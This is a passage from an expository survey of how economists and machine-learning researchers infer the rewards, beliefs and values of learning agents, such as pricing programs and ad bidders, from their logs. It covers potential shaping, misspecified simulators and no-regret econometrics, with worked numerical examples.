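where π(a|s) is the probability of a in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Choice probabilities therefore reveal how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good either of them is. Because β and the reward scale can't be told apart either, assume from here on that the analyst knows β.

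Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of quantities the analyst can observe. Suppose the pricing program with ten prices has the four seasons as its states. Its policy contains 36 free numbers, nine for each season, because each season's ten price probabilities must add up to one. From these 36 numbers, the analyst must work out 161 unknowns: 40 rewards, a discount factor, and 120 numbers describing the program's beliefs about which season will follow each price in each season.

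Beliefs are on the list because they can explain the same behaviour as preferences. An agent that never leaves a state may dislike the alternatives, or it may wrongly believe that it can't leave. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those probabilities from the log. Sometimes the analyst can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that sets the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and infers what servers believe about the effect of serve direction.

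Different discount factors, paired with different rewards, can also produce the same behaviour, so analysts often assume a value for the discount factor. Even if the analyst knows the discount factor and the beliefs, there are 40 rewards to determine from only 36 observed numbers. The shortfall of four is one per state, which holds for any number of states and actions.

### Potential shaping

The shortfall corresponds to a particular way of changing the rewards, called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace each reward r with

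r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

using the expected value of Φ(next state) if the outcome is uncertain. The agent gains a discounted Φ when it arrives in a state and loses the same Φ when it takes its next step, so along any path the added terms cancel, except for the Φ of the starting state. Every plan from a given state therefore changes in value by the same amount, and the best plan is still the best.

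The same is true of an agent that chooses with some randomness. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Shaping changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the choice probabilities depend only on the differences between those values. Conversely, if two reward functions that depend on the state and action produce the same choice probabilities, with the same transitions and discount factor, they must differ by potential shaping.

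Economists and computer scientists reached this result in stages. In the early 1990s, Rust and other economists showed that choices don't determine rewards without further restrictions. Andrew Ng and colleagues described potential shaping in 1999, and a year later Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged the ambiguity in the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning. Kang credits the converse to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021), who stated it in reinforcement learning terms.

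### An agent with two states

Suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B. In each state it can "stay" or "go" to the other, and its discount factor is 0.9. The table shows its original rewards and its rewards after shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| A, go | 1 | 10 |
| B, stay | 0 | −1 |
| B, go | 0.5 | −9.5 |

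For example, going from B to A originally pays 0.5, and shaping changes this to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9.5.

Alternating between the states is the best policy with either set of rewards. Starting from B, alternating forever is worth 7.37 with the original rewards and −2.63 with the shaped ones, while staying forever is worth 0 and −10 respectively. Shaping lowers both values by exactly 10. An agent that chose with some randomness (β = 5) would "go" about 98 per cent of the time in either state with either set of rewards.

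The two sets of rewards still describe very different motives. With the original rewards, the agent gets an immediate reward for leaving B, but with the shaped rewards it takes a large penalty for leaving B, only so that it can collect 10 the next time it leaves A.

Now suppose that "go" stops working in B, so that the agent stays where it is but still receives the reward for the action. With the original rewards, it keeps choosing "go", because 0.5 is better than 0. With the shaped rewards, it chooses "stay", because −1 is better than −9.5. The analyst could not have predicted from the old log which action the agent would choose.

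The example assumes that the reward comes from choosing "go", not from arriving in A. If the shaping terms depended on where the agent ended up, a failed "go" would give a reward of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −0.5, which is better than −1, so the agent would keep trying. The analyst can't tell from the log which assumption is right either, because it contains no failed "go".

An action's reward can vary with its outcome, but behaviour depends only on the average over outcomes. The analyst can therefore raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing any prediction, as long as the average stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats this redistribution as separate from potential shaping, and proves that the two together account for all the ambiguity in the reward function of an agent that follows the usual choice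 formula.

Redistribution can make even a small change in the environment matter. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 1,000 for success and −1,000 for failure averages zero, so the agent behaves as it would with no reward at all. If the success rate rises to 51 per cent, the average becomes 20, which could outweigh everything else the agent cares about. The paper proves more generally that after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. This is a worst case, and an analyst with good reason to rule out rewards in the thousands would face much less uncertainty.

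An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less about its reward function. If the original reward for leaving B were 5 instead of 0.5, a perfect maximiser would still alternate and produce the same log. An agent that sometimes chose "stay" would do so less often in B if the reward were 5, and the analyst could measure the difference. Some randomness in a system's choices helps the analyst, provided the randomness follows the assumed formula.

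### Conclusions that survive the ambiguity

Every reward function that fits the policy predicts the same behaviour as long as the environment's transitions and the discount factor don't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for agents that follow the choice formula, all the compatible reward functions also rank every possible policy in the same order. The analyst can therefore work out which of two policies scores higher under the agent's reward function, even if the agent has never followed either of them. By contrast, the behaviour of a perfect maximiser reveals the best policy but usually not how the others rank.

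An ambiguous reward function can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, which estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The service needed to predict which routes people would prefer, and it could do that even if other reward functions also fitted the data.

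Some predictions about new conditions are also the same under both reward functions. Suppose a regulator charges the agent 2 each time it leaves B, in the same units as the rewards. The original reward for leaving B falls to −1.5 and the shaped one to −11.5. In both cases the agent now goes to B and stays there, because subtracting the same amount from both sets of rewards leaves them differing only by shaping. Removing one of the agent's options also leaves the predictions in agreement. Predictions become unreliable when the change affects where actions lead or how much weight the agent gives to the future. For a perfect maximiser, however, even predictions about the charge are unreliable, because the charge would stop the agent from leaving B if the original reward for leaving were 0.5 but not if it were 5.

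The ambiguity also shrinks when actions don't affect later states. Shaping then adds the same amount to every action in a state, so the differences between the actions' rewards are identified. If today's price did not affect tomorrow's demand or rivals' prices, a log of the pricing program's choices would be enough to identify the difference in reward between any two prices in each season. In many markets, rivals do respond to prices, so the full ambiguity remains.

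All these results assume exponential discounting, which means a constant discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider agents that discount in other ways, such as dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Suppose such an agent is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a reward of 30. Before joining, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it wants to join and exercise. Once it has joined, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home without exercising. Because the agent's preferences change over time, it's no longer obvious which policy counts as the best. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about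 the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Making the estimate unique

The structural model in indirect inference lets only a few parameters vary. As with the moving average, this restriction can make the estimate unique without ensuring that it is correct.

Economists often restrict the model by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In the bus-engine application, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst specifies the replacement cost in advance. Given the discount factor and the transition probabilities, the analyst can then calculate all the other rewards. The choice probabilities give each action's value relative to the anchor, and the anchor's known reward fixes the level of those values. Subtracting the discounted future value from each action's value leaves its immediate reward.

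In the two-state example, suppose the analyst assumes that the reward for staying is 0 in both states. Shaping changes this reward by 0.9Φ − Φ = −0.1Φ, so the assumption rules out any Φ other than zero and leaves the original rewards as the only solution. If the shaped rewards were the true ones, the analyst would still obtain the original rewards. The model would fit perfectly but wrongly predict that the agent keeps choosing "go" after "go" stops working in B.

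Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate. The anchor doesn't rule out any behaviour, so it does no harm if the analyst only wants to describe the agent in its present environment. For the same reason, behaviour in that environment can't reveal that the anchor is wrong, and the error appears only when the environment changes.

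Other restrictions are easier to check. Some machine-learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the agent's state, not its action. The agent in the example contradicts this assumption because it prefers both leaving A for B and leaving B for A. A reward based on location alone could make it prefer at most one of these moves, the one to the better location.

When this kind of restriction is true, it can be very useful. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A method that separated a state-based reward from the shaping terms allowed the robot to learn a new crawling gait, while one that only matched the demonstrated behaviour failed completely. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably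 connected, and the training procedure reaches its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

More data makes an estimate more precise but doesn't show that the model behind it is correct. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as the distance and duration of a journey. They prove that the squared error of the estimated weights, adjusted for how strongly each weight affects the fit, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The result holds even if no combination of the features could have produced the behaviour. In that case, the estimates approach the weights that fit best, called the pseudo-true value. For the revenue-maximising seller, more price data would only make the mistaken cost estimate of zero more precise.

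An analyst can instead keep the whole set of reward functions that fit and ask how much the ambiguity matters for a particular purpose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods arbitrarily pick one reward function from the set and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the action whose worst outcome over the set is least bad, and reporting how bad that outcome could be. For predicting the two-state agent in its original environment, the worst-case loss is zero. If "go" might fail, the worst-case loss is no longer zero, and the analyst would know to collect more evidence, perhaps by observing the agent in a second environment.

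### Separating rewards from rationality

So far the analyst has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both parts.

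Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always some planner that connects them. Several explanations fit the two-state agent, for example:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | The original rewards |
| Chooses the worst plan | The original rewards with their signs reversed |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for "go", 0 for "stay" |
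| Ignores rewards and always chooses "go" | 0 for everything |

In every environment, a planner that picks the worst plan under the sign-reversed reward behaves exactly like an ordinary maximiser of the original reward. When "go" stops working in B, both explanations predict that the agent will keep choosing it. Observing the agent under new conditions can reduce the shaping ambiguity, but it can't distinguish these two explanations.

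The consequences could be serious for anyone acting on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Most of the paper argues that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy can be used to compute it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The explanations in the last two rows of the table come close to that minimum, because a little extra code can construct them from the policy. A realistic account of a person's preferences and biases contains more information and probably needs a longer program. Reversing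 the signs of both the planner and the rewards adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the reversed account of a person is about as simple as the realistic one.

The argument isn't a complete proof, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and some contrived languages would make the true explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this. They describe their main results as semi-formal and say they hold for any "reasonable" language.

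Critics have objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the world by combining laws with initial conditions, and these can be combined in equally degenerate ways, such as an empty law with a complete list of everything that happens. If simplicity can't separate planners from rewards, perhaps it can't separate laws from initial conditions either, yet scientists rely on simplicity all the time. A follow-up to the paper, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, suggests why the cases differ in practice. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable, because people use them only to predict. Two accounts of an agent's preferences may also make the same predictions, but someone trying to satisfy those preferences would do opposite things depending on which account they believed.

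Another objection is that people may not have a reward function in their heads, so there may be no true split to find. This would make the uncertainty less mysterious, but an observer would still have to decide which of the person's choices to treat as mistakes.

The argument from simplicity is weaker for some computer programs than for people. Human biases take a long description, but "choose the best plan" is very short. If a program maximises a simple reward, the true explanation may be about as short as the degenerate ones, in which case simplicity doesn't count against it. Simplicity still gives little reason to prefer the true explanation to the version with both signs reversed.

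Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward function, which behaviour alone can't supply. For a pricing program, the necessary assumption may be modest. An auditor who sees persistently high prices could in principle explain them by a program that is rewarded for low prices but always acts to minimise its reward. Anyone who knows how companies build pricing programs would be right to reject this explanation immediately, but they would be relying on that knowledge and not on the log.

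## What does the estimate mean if the simulated agent is the wrong kind of agent?

An analyst who knows how companies build pricing programs can rule out absurd explanations of a log, but will rarely know which learning algorithm a particular program runs. The analyst has to guess, and the guess becomes the structural model. Indirect inference will still return an estimate if the analyst simulates a learner with a constant learning rate when the real program follows a table that it stopped updating months ago.

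### Two kinds of wrong model

A wrong auxiliary model does little harm because indirect inference corrects for it. But the correction works only if the simulated program behaves like the real one at the true parameter values. If the structural model is wrong, the real log can contain patterns that the simulation can't produce at any value of θ, or produces only at a wrong one.

Suppose the structural model implies that two statistics approach θ and 2θ in long samples, but in the real data they approach 1 and 4. The first statistic requires θ = 1 and the second requires θ = 2. With weights w₁ and w₂, the analyst minimises

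w₁(1 − θ)² + w₂(4 − 2θ)²,

which gives θ = (w₁ + 8w₂)/(w₁ + 4w₂). Equal weights yield 1.8, the first statistic alone yields 1, and the second alone yields 2. Each answer is a pseudo-true value, and the analyst's weights decide which one the estimate approaches. If the data had approached 1 and 2, as the model requires for θ = 1, every choice of weights would have given 1.

Even with equal weights, the estimate depends on the units in which the statistics are measured. If the analyst measured the second statistic in units twice as large, the model would imply θ for both statistics, the data would approach 1 and 2, and equal weights would give an estimate of 1.5. The usual advice to weight statistics by their precision doesn't solve this, because the model may get the most precise statistic wrong. Dridi and Renault conclude in *Semi-Parametric Indirect Inference* (2000) that a wrong structural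 model generally has no unique pseudo-true value.

In this example, the distance never reaches zero, so the analyst has a warning that the model may be wrong. A later section covers tests based on the remaining distance. Dridi and Renault also describe a case without any warning, in which a wrong model fits perfectly at the wrong parameter values.

Suppose the program that chooses between two suppliers has a learning rate α of 0.2 and a choice precision β of 2.5, and the first supplier pays 0.2 more on average. A developer also gave the program a fixed preference for the first supplier, which adds 0.5 to each day's log-odds of choosing it. The analyst's simulated learner has no such preference. The analyst matches two statistics, the effect of the latest payoff gap on the log-odds and the average log-odds.

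In the real log, the effect of the latest gap is βα = 0.5, and the average log-odds are 2.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1. In the simulation the average is 0.2β, so the analyst needs β = 5 to reach 1, and then α = 0.1 to keep βα at 0.5. Both statistics match exactly, but the analyst concludes that the program learns half as fast and chooses twice as precisely as it really does.

### Estimating some parameters from a wrong simulator

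The same simulator can give the right answer with different statistics. Suppose the analyst ignores the average and matches the effects of the two latest payoff gaps, which are 0.50 and 0.40. Their ratio is 1 − α, so α = 0.2, and their size then gives β = 2.5. The simulated learner still lacks the preference, but this doesn't affect the match because the preference shifts the log-odds equally every day and leaves the payoff effects unchanged, provided the regression has an intercept and covers enough past payoffs.

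Dridi and Renault turn this idea into a general method. They divide the parameters into θ₁, which the analyst cares about, and θ₂, which the simulator needs in order to run. The method is "semi-parametric" because the analyst trusts the theory behind θ₁ but not the rest of the simulator. They aim to estimate θ₁ correctly even if the value found for θ₂ doesn't describe anything real.

This works if the simulator, with θ₁ at its true value and θ₂ at some suitable value, reproduces all the auxiliary statistics in long samples. Dridi and Renault call this full encompassing. If the binding function is also one-to-one, the estimate of θ₁ is consistent. Often the simulator can reproduce only some of the statistics, as in the supplier example. The analyst can then match those alone, under a weaker condition called partial encompassing. The chosen statistics must still determine θ₁, along with any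 part of θ₂ that affects them. The analyst can set the rest of θ₂ to any convenient value, because it has no effect on the chosen statistics in long samples.

The standard errors also need correcting. The usual factor of 1 + 1/S assumes that simulated statistics vary from sample to sample as much as real ones, but they may not if the simulator is wrong. Dridi and Renault derive a formula that allows the amount of variation to differ.

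It is hard to know which statistics to trust. Suppose that, instead of a fixed preference, the program has a habit of repeating its last choice. When a high payoff leads it to choose a supplier, the habit leads it to choose that supplier again, so the effects of older payoffs fade more slowly than they would through learning alone. An analyst who matched the payoff effects with a simulator that lacked the habit would underestimate the learning rate. The statistics that worked for the fixed preference fail here, so choosing the right ones requires some idea of what the simulator leaves out. Using fewer statistics reduces the risk of including one that biases the estimate, but it also makes the estimate less precise.

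The parameter of interest must also have a meaning outside the simulator. Dridi and Renault assume that θ₁ has a true value in the real process. Theory might define that value through some average relationship in the data. A program that reads its prices from a fixed table has no positive learning rate to recover, even if a simulated learner fits its log well.

### Small errors in inverse reinforcement learning

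Inferring a reward function requires a behavioural model, a rule for how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calculates how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when this rule is wrong. The paper's distance measure is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an error of 0.5 is roughly what an analyst would get by picking a reward function at random.

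By this measure, an error in choice precision is harmless, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not how they rank policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the usual choice formula tolerates only this error if the whole ranking must be correct. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model, in which the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions.

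An analyst who only wants to know which policy is best can accept larger errors in the simulated agent. The usual formula gives the right answer for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. It would work, for example, for a pricing program that chose more erratically in winter than in summer. By contrast, a model that assumes perfect maximisation is not robust to any error.

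Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose a program can pay 90 now to receive 101 one step later, or do nothing. Its discount factor is 0.9, so investing is worth −90 + 0.9 × 101 = 0.9, and the program usually invests. An analyst who knows β and the return, but not the cost, can infer from the choice probabilities that investing is worth 0.9. If they assume a discount factor of 0.92, they will infer a cost of 0.92 × 101 − 0.9 = 92.02. At the program's real discount factor, investing at that cost would lose 1.12, so the inferred rewards make doing nothing the better plan.

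The analyst's model still predicts the program's current choices, because the wrong cost and the wrong discount factor offset each other. The mistake matters when somebody combines the inferred rewards with a better estimate of the discount factor, or treats 92.02 as the company's actual cost. When the payments are larger, a smaller error in the discount factor can reverse the ranking. If the return were 101,000 and investing were still worth 0.9, an error of 0.00001 would be enough.

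Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any error in the discount factor, however small. If actions have any influence on later states, the analyst cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. They prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities, which analysts usually estimate from the log, with some error. After 10,000 attempts at the action described earlier, which yields 1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability, the estimated success rate has a standard error of half a percentage point, enough to change the estimated average payoff by 10.

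Even with the right behavioural model, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of two actions. Suppose β is 1. An agent chooses an action 50.25 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the alternative, and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. In a log of 10,000 choices, the standard error is half a percentage point, as large as the gap between these two figures, so 10,000 choices are too few to reliably distinguish two reward functions with opposite rankings. Ruling out reward functions with tiny numbers would not solve the problem, because potential shaping can add large numbers that cancel out, so that behaviour still depends on tiny differences.

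These theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate note that an analyst may be able to avoid that case by restricting the possible reward functions, provided the true one is still included. If the analyst of the investing program knew that no payment exceeded 200, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor could change the inferred cost by at most 0.2. Experimental evidence is also less discouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

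### Market simulators that fit for different reasons

The analyst can't check the learning algorithm directly, but treating a good fit as evidence for the structural model is risky. For example, researchers fitted two stock market simulators to exchange data, even though the traders in one have almost nothing in common with the traders in the other.

*Stochastic simulation framework for the Limit Order Book using liquidity motivated agents* (Panayi and Peters, 2015) simulates the limit order book, an exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. One simulated agent represents all the traders who post and cancel offers, and another represents all those who accept them. Neither agent learns or maximises anything. For each ten-second interval, the model draws the numbers of new offers, cancellations and trades from probability distributions that allow activity at different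 prices to be correlated. Panayi and Peters chose this design partly because they could not claim to know real traders' strategies.

They used a version of indirect inference with two auxiliary models to fit the model to a day of trading in shares of the bank BNP Paribas on Chi-X, a European exchange. One was a GARCH model of how the variability of one-minute returns changes over the day, and the other was a time-series model of the volume of outstanding orders. They looked for parameter values that no other candidate beat on both distances, rather than adding the distances. They found eight, each a different compromise between matching prices and matching volumes. In the example with statistics θ and 2θ, the same approach would keep every value from 1 to 2. This avoids an arbitrary choice of weights but leaves the analyst without a single estimate to report.

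The traders in *Stock market microstructure inference via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Lussange, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2019) do learn. Each uses one reinforcement-learning algorithm to forecast prices and another to trade on the forecasts, with rewards for accuracy and profit. Lussange and colleagues calibrated the simulator to daily prices and volumes from 2007 to 2018, using a random half of 640 stocks traded continuously on the London Stock Exchange. The simulated market reproduced the distribution of daily returns and many of their correlations over time, but it reproduced volatility over long periods less well.

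Lussange and colleagues conclude that learning makes the simulation more realistic. The calibration gives little support for this, because it adjusted only four settings: the number of traders, how far from their own valuations they would trade, how much companies' underlying values varied, and how large a loss would bankrupt a trader. Each trader's learning rate came from a fixed range of 0.05 to 0.20, and the reward functions were part of the design. The good fit therefore does not estimate how fast real investors learn or what they want.

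Lussange and colleagues did not show that learning improved the fit, because they did not compare their market's fit with that of a market whose traders didn't learn. They did simulate traders who acted at random, but compared the two groups on earnings, not on how closely each market resembled London's. The second half of the stocks could not provide a demanding test either, because its statistical features were virtually identical to those of the first half.

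The two studies used different stocks, periods and time scales, so their results can't show which simulator fits better. They do show that simulated traders can reproduce familiar market patterns, such as alternating calm and volatile periods, whether they pursue profit or have no goal. These patterns are therefore weak evidence about what real traders are optimising.

The difference between the simulators would matter to a regulator. Panayi and Peters used their simulator to predict the effect of limiting how many orders a trader may submit for each completed trade, and found that the limit could prevent extreme price swings within the day. Their agents have no objective, so unlike real trading firms, they can't look for a new strategy that makes money under the rule. A simulator with learning traders might predict a different result even if it fitted the old data equally well.

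### Prediction and response to a change

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (September 2026) directly tests whether models that predict behaviour better also give better answers about what would happen if part of the input changed. Its participants were simulated, so the correct answers were known. In the main task, each participant made 200 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. Participants learned from rewards and also tended either to repeat or to avoid their last choice. The study varied the balance between these two influences, with a reward weight of 1 meaning that only rewards mattered.

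Four models then learned to predict the choices. Three were neural networks: a recurrent network (GRU), a Transformer, and the language model LLaMA, fine-tuned on the task. The fourth was a simple learner with the same learning rate and choice precision for every participant. To test the models' responses, the study replaced each participant's past rewards with another participant's, left the past choices unchanged, and measured how the predicted probabilities moved. It then made the same replacement in the true agent. This test swaps rewards rather than removing them, and it does not show how a live agent's later choices would have unfolded.

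The table gives the results at a reward weight of 1. Prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the actual choice, and random guessing would score 1.386. Response error measures how far the change in a model's probabilities was from the change in the true agent's. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Model | Prediction error | Response error |
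|---|---|---|
| True agent | 0.356 | 0 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple learner | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple learner made the worst predictions but responded to the swap most like the true agent. The swap raised the true agent's prediction error by 2.07 and LLaMA's by only 0.19. These participants used only rewards, so an analyst who took LLaMA's small change as a sign that they hardly used rewards would have been wrong.

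Past choices explain much of the discrepancy. A participant who keeps choosing an option has probably earned good rewards from it, so a flexible model can predict the next choice without relying much on the rewards. A version of LLaMA given no reward data scored 0.475, still better than the simple learner with full information.

The ranking changed in a second task, in which participants searched a five-by-five grid where neighbouring squares had similar rewards. At a reward weight of 1, LLaMA had lower prediction error (1.946 against 2.182) and lower response error (0.368 against 0.487) than the simple learner. The simple learner couldn't generalise from one square to its neighbours, whereas in the first task it updated its values by the same rule as the true agent. The results therefore don't favour simple models in general, and they rest on a single fine-tuning run of LLaMA for each condition.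 They do show that an analyst can't judge a model's answers about changed inputs by the quality of its predictions.

The study also fitted a model from the correct family to each participant's early choices. The fitted model's responses could stay close to the true agent's, although its parameters were often ambiguous. In a separate check on the first task, between 85 and 97 per cent of participants, depending on the reward weight, had several parameter settings that tied exactly for the best fit. For some questions, simulating the right kind of agent may matter more than finding a unique estimate of its parameters.

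An auditor could run a similar check before relying on a fitted model of a pricing program. The auditor would simulate several learning algorithms that the developer could plausibly have used, fit the model to each simulated log, and test whether it correctly predicted how each algorithm would respond to a change in payoffs. If the predictions were wrong for one of the algorithms, the model would be unsafe for predicting how a program that uses such an algorithm would respond. Correct predictions would be reassuring only if the program's real algorithm resembled one the auditor had simulated.

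## What can be recovered from algorithms' prices and bids without knowing the algorithm?

An auditor who can't list every algorithm a developer might have used can instead assume that the algorithm keeps regret small, which engineers design many learning programs to do. Regret is the payoff an agent lost by not playing the best fixed action throughout. If a pricing program earned an average of $95 a day, and the best fixed price, $12, would have earned $97, its regret is $2 a day.

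Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews these programs. One of them, exponential weights, gives each action a probability that grows with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With a well-chosen learning rate, its expected regret per round after n rounds is at most

2h√(ln k / n),

where k is the number of actions and h is the largest possible payoff. With ten prices and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 3 per cent of h. It holds for any sequence of payoffs, so rivals can change their prices however they like. Some simple programs have no such guarantee. For example, a program that always picks the action with the best record so far can earn nothing from two actions that take turns paying 1, although sticking to either would have paid 1 every other round.

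An analyst who assumes that the learner has small regret doesn't need to simulate it or know its learning rate or choice precision. The analyst still needs to know how payoffs depend on actions, except for the quantity being estimated.

### From small regret to a range of values

Suppose a program bids for advertising slots and its owner pays for each click. An auditor wants to know how much a click is worth to the owner and can work out how many clicks other bids would have won. The figures below are for a thousand auctions.

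| Bids | Clicks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The program's actual bids | 100 | $50 |
| A high bid every time | 120 | $80 |
| A low bid every time | 70 | $20 |

Bidding high would have brought 20 more clicks for an extra $30. If the program has no regret, those clicks were worth no more than $30, so a click is worth at most $1.50. Bidding low would have saved $30 and lost 30 clicks, so a click is worth at least $1. The log is consistent with any value between these limits. If the auditor allows for a regret of $3 per thousand auctions, the range widens to $0.90–$1.65.

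Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, developed this method. For every alternative bid b, the value v and the regret ε must satisfy

v ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε,

where ΔP(b) is the number of extra clicks that b would have won and ΔC(b) is the extra cost. The pairs of v and ε that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex set, which is easy to compute.

Sometimes no value per click is consistent with zero regret. If the high bid had cost $70 in total and the low bid $10, a click would have to be worth both at most $1 and at least $1.33. The smallest regret that makes these inequalities compatible is $4, and the only value that then fits is $1.20. An analyst who wants a single number can report this one, but cannot tell from the log whether the program's regret was that small. If the regret was $10, any value from $1 to $1.50 would fit.

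### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of auctions on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, because software was more likely to be setting those bids. The nine accounts belonged to advertisers in one industry, and each had many listings. A listing pairs an ad with a search term and has its own bid. The researchers assumed that a click on a given listing was worth the same all week. For each listing, they then picked the value per click that made regret the smallest share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

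For almost 30 per cent of an account's listings, the smallest possible regret was practically zero. For the rest, it was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. On average, advertisers bid about 60 per cent of the estimated value of a click. Bidding less than the full value is normal in this type of auction, but the study had no independent record of what clicks were worth, so it can't show whether the 60 per cent figure is accurate.

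The estimates are most doubtful for listings with high regret. A program that misses a third of the attainable profit may still be learning, which is how Nekipelov and colleagues interpret these listings. Or it may be optimising something other than this week's profit, such as the number of new customers. We can't tell which from the inequalities.

Later work gives the general approach some support. Hartline describes a refinement that treats values with lower regret as more likely, and reports that in experiments with human players it predicted better than classical models, which assume players have reached an equilibrium. A related method predicted how bidders would respond to changes, such as a different supply of advertising slots, better than classical methods did.

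The Bing study also depended on unusually good data. Because Microsoft ran the auctions, the researchers had the other advertisers' bids and could calculate the result of any alternative bid. An auditor with only one program's bids couldn't do this.

### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

A seller's costs often differ from one item to the next, and the analyst may see only its prices. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, show how to estimate the distribution of costs in this case. They assume that regret vanishes in the long run for each level of cost. Across all the items that cost the seller $400, for example, the pricing program must eventually do at least as well as if it had charged the best single price for them.

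The analyst can't check directly whether sellers have no regret without knowing their costs, so Lomys and Magnolfi use a connection with game theory. Imagine a mediator who draws one round at random from the log and offers to make every seller charge what it charged in that round. Before seeing the draw, each seller can accept the offer or commit to a fixed price. If every seller is willing to accept, the distribution of prices in the log is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Accepting gives a seller the average profit it made in the log, while committing gives it the average profit the fixed price would have made against the same rival prices. The condition for equilibrium is therefore the same as the condition for having no regret.

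When costs vary and are private, the equilibrium is called a Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. Each seller knows its own cost before it decides, and the costs must follow the distribution the analyst is testing. Lomys and Magnolfi prove that regret vanishes if and only if the combined record of prices and costs converges to the set of these equilibria.

The observed price frequencies may never settle at one point in the set of equilibrium predictions, because sellers can keep cycling through prices forever. Most statistical methods assume that the frequencies approach fixed values as the sample grows. Lomys and Magnolfi therefore define the identified set as all the cost distributions for which the price frequencies approach the set of equilibrium predictions in the long run.

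For a log of finite length, they take each candidate cost distribution and have a computer check whether some approximate equilibrium could have produced the observed price frequencies. They keep the candidates that pass. The result depends on how approximate the equilibrium may be, and they set this tolerance from the known speed at which regret shrinks. In the most cautious case, the program sees only its own profits, and payoffs may change in the worst possible way. For a 95 per cent confidence region, the tolerance for a seller with a given cost is then

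ε = 20Mh√(φ ln k / n),

where n is the number of rounds, k is the number of prices, φ is how often that cost occurs, h is the largest possible difference in profit, and M is the number of cost levels, added up over all sellers. The 20 comes from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds 20 times its average at most 5 per cent of the time.

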